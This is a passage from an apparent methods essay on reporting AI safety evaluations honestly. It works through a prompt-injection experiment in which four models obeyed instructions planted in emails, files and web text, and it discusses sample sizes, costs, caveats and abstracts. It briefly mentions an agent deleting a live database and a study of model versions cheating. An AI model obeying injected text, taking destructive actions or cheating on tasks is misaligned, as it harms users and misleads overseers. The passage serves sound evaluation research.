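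| C obeyed these texts more often than A | 7 against 1 of 15, p = 0.035 | Suggestive |
| The email text worked more often than the file text | 13 against 5 of 20, p = 0.025 | Suggestive |
| A had the lowest total | 1 against 4 of 15 for B, p = 0.33 | Descriptive |
| The file text never worked on A or B | 0 of 5 each, upper limit 43% | Descriptive |
| The web text always worked on D | 5 of 5, lower limit 57% | Descriptive |

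A "descriptive" finding is true of these trials but supports no conclusion about future ones. "Suggestive" findings would each be significant if they were the only comparison, so they are worth testing in a new experiment. The classification is the same whether the team corrects for all 39 comparisons or only the six it planned. With six, the threshold is 0.0083, and the same two differences between models pass.

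Rerunning the two interrupted email trials affected all three suggestive findings. If the team had instead counted them as failed attacks, Model C's total would be five and the email total 11. The p-value would rise from 0.035 to 0.17 for C against A and from 0.025 to 0.11 for email against file, but fall from 0.014 to 0.002 for D against C. The service failure justified the reruns, but a reader who knows about them will put less trust in comparisons that two trials can change this much.

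Even the well-supported differences apply only to the three texts tested. Model D did worse than Model A on all three, but if the two models were equally vulnerable to attacks in general, one of them would still do worse on all three texts one time in four. The evidence for differences between attack types is weaker, because every email trial used the same text. That text may have been the most persuasive of the three, and might have worked as well in a file.

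An honest summary is longer than the original, though not by much.

> All four models obeyed an injected instruction at least once. On the same three texts, Model D did so in 14 of 15 trials, far more often than Model A (1 of 15) or Model B (4 of 15). Model C, with 7 of 15, may lie in between. We cannot rank A, B and C, because with 15 trials per model we could reliably detect only differences of about 56 percentage points or more. The email text worked in 13 of 20 trials and the file text in 5 of 20, but we chose this comparison after seeing the results and tested only one text of each type. We excluded no completed trials and repeated two of Model C's trials after a service failure.

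The warning about Model D is at least as strong as before. Model A now looks less safe, because the summary opens with a successful attack on it.

### The cost of more trials

More trials are sometimes clearly affordable, though researchers often say they are not. The November run of the 44-version study cost $121.99 for 2,220 trials, or about five and a half cents each, and took about 11 hours on one personal computer. Its tasks were tiny, with a median of seven actions per trial. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 cost an average of $17.18 per task in *PLE*.

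Suppose the team in the worked example wants an 80% chance of distinguishing a 35% rate from a 65% rate. By the usual approximation, it needs about 40 trials per model, or 160 for all four. All 160 trials would cost about $9 at the lower price and about $2,750 at the higher one. The higher cost would be a real obstacle for a student, but probably not for a company preparing to advertise its model as the safest.

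A team that can't run more trials can also ask a narrower question. Running the same 60 trials on two models instead of four reduces the smallest detectable difference from about 56 points to roughly 40. Using more attack texts with fewer repeats of each would give better evidence about attacks in general, as using more tasks did for the coding benchmarks. Dividing the trials among four models and three attack types leaves too few in each cell to support a comparison after correction.

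The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science acknowledges that outside evaluators often have little money, and leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. A small budget can justify running five trials per cell, but not making a claim that needs 40. Reporting counts, exclusions and the number of comparisons costs nothing extra, and a claim that a behavior occurred at least once needs no further trials after it has been observed.

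### Do caveats bury real warnings?

A more serious worry is that caveats about uncertainty could obscure safety problems. If an agent has wiped a database once, people should hear about it, but they may conclude from a paragraph on confidence intervals that nothing much happened. Companies could also dismiss an inconvenient result as "not significant".

A report of a harmful behavior should first state, without caveats, that it happened. "The agent deleted the live database in one of five trials" needs no hedge, and a reader can act on it immediately. The next sentence should say how uncertain the rate is, which usually makes the warning stronger. The Wilson interval for one in five is 4% to 62%, so the true rate may be three times the observed one. Caveats matter even more for reassuring results. If a report says only "no successful attacks in five trials", readers may not realize that the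 true rate could be as high as 43%.

Acting on a finding also does not require statistical significance. If a guard against email attacks is easy to add, an operator should add it on suggestive evidence, or even less, because little is lost if it turns out to be unnecessary. Retiring a model that thousands of people depend on calls for better evidence. If a paper reports the strength of the evidence separately from the recommended action, readers with different stakes can make different decisions. Inflating the evidence to get attention makes it harder for them to do so, and readers may be less willing to believe the same researchers next time.

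### Disclaimers and abstracts

Most readers see only the abstract, the main table and perhaps a news story, so they miss a small-sample warning in the limitations section. Many authors nevertheless believe that this warning is enough to make their report honest. Akkil and colleagues disclaimed any ranking of the models in their simulated towns, but headline writers still ranked them.

Careful papers can make this mistake too. In their abstract, Ozer and colleagues describe their study as preregistered and report that cheating was more concentrated in a few versions from July 2026 onward. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all versions cheat equally, was 0.48 for versions from July onward and 0.15 for earlier ones. The team chose July after seeing the data but says so only in the body of the paper, so readers of the abstract will probably assume the comparison was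 preregistered. Adding "a cut-off we chose after seeing the data" to the abstract would have prevented this. The paper's interval for the gap, from 0.14 to 0.53, also does not account for the choice of date.

A 200-word abstract has no room for every qualification, but an author can leave out a claim if its qualification doesn't fit. A useful test is to read the abstract and the main table without the rest of the paper, and ask whether each sentence is still true as an ordinary reader would understand it. If "Model A was the safest" is accurate only with a qualification on page 14, the author should cut it.

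A table sorted by success rate can lead readers to treat each model as better than the one below it, even when their intervals almost coincide. Listing the models alphabetically or by release date, with each model's counts and interval in its row, mostly avoids this. It also makes a gap like Model D's easier to notice, because readers find it in the numbers rather than in the row order.
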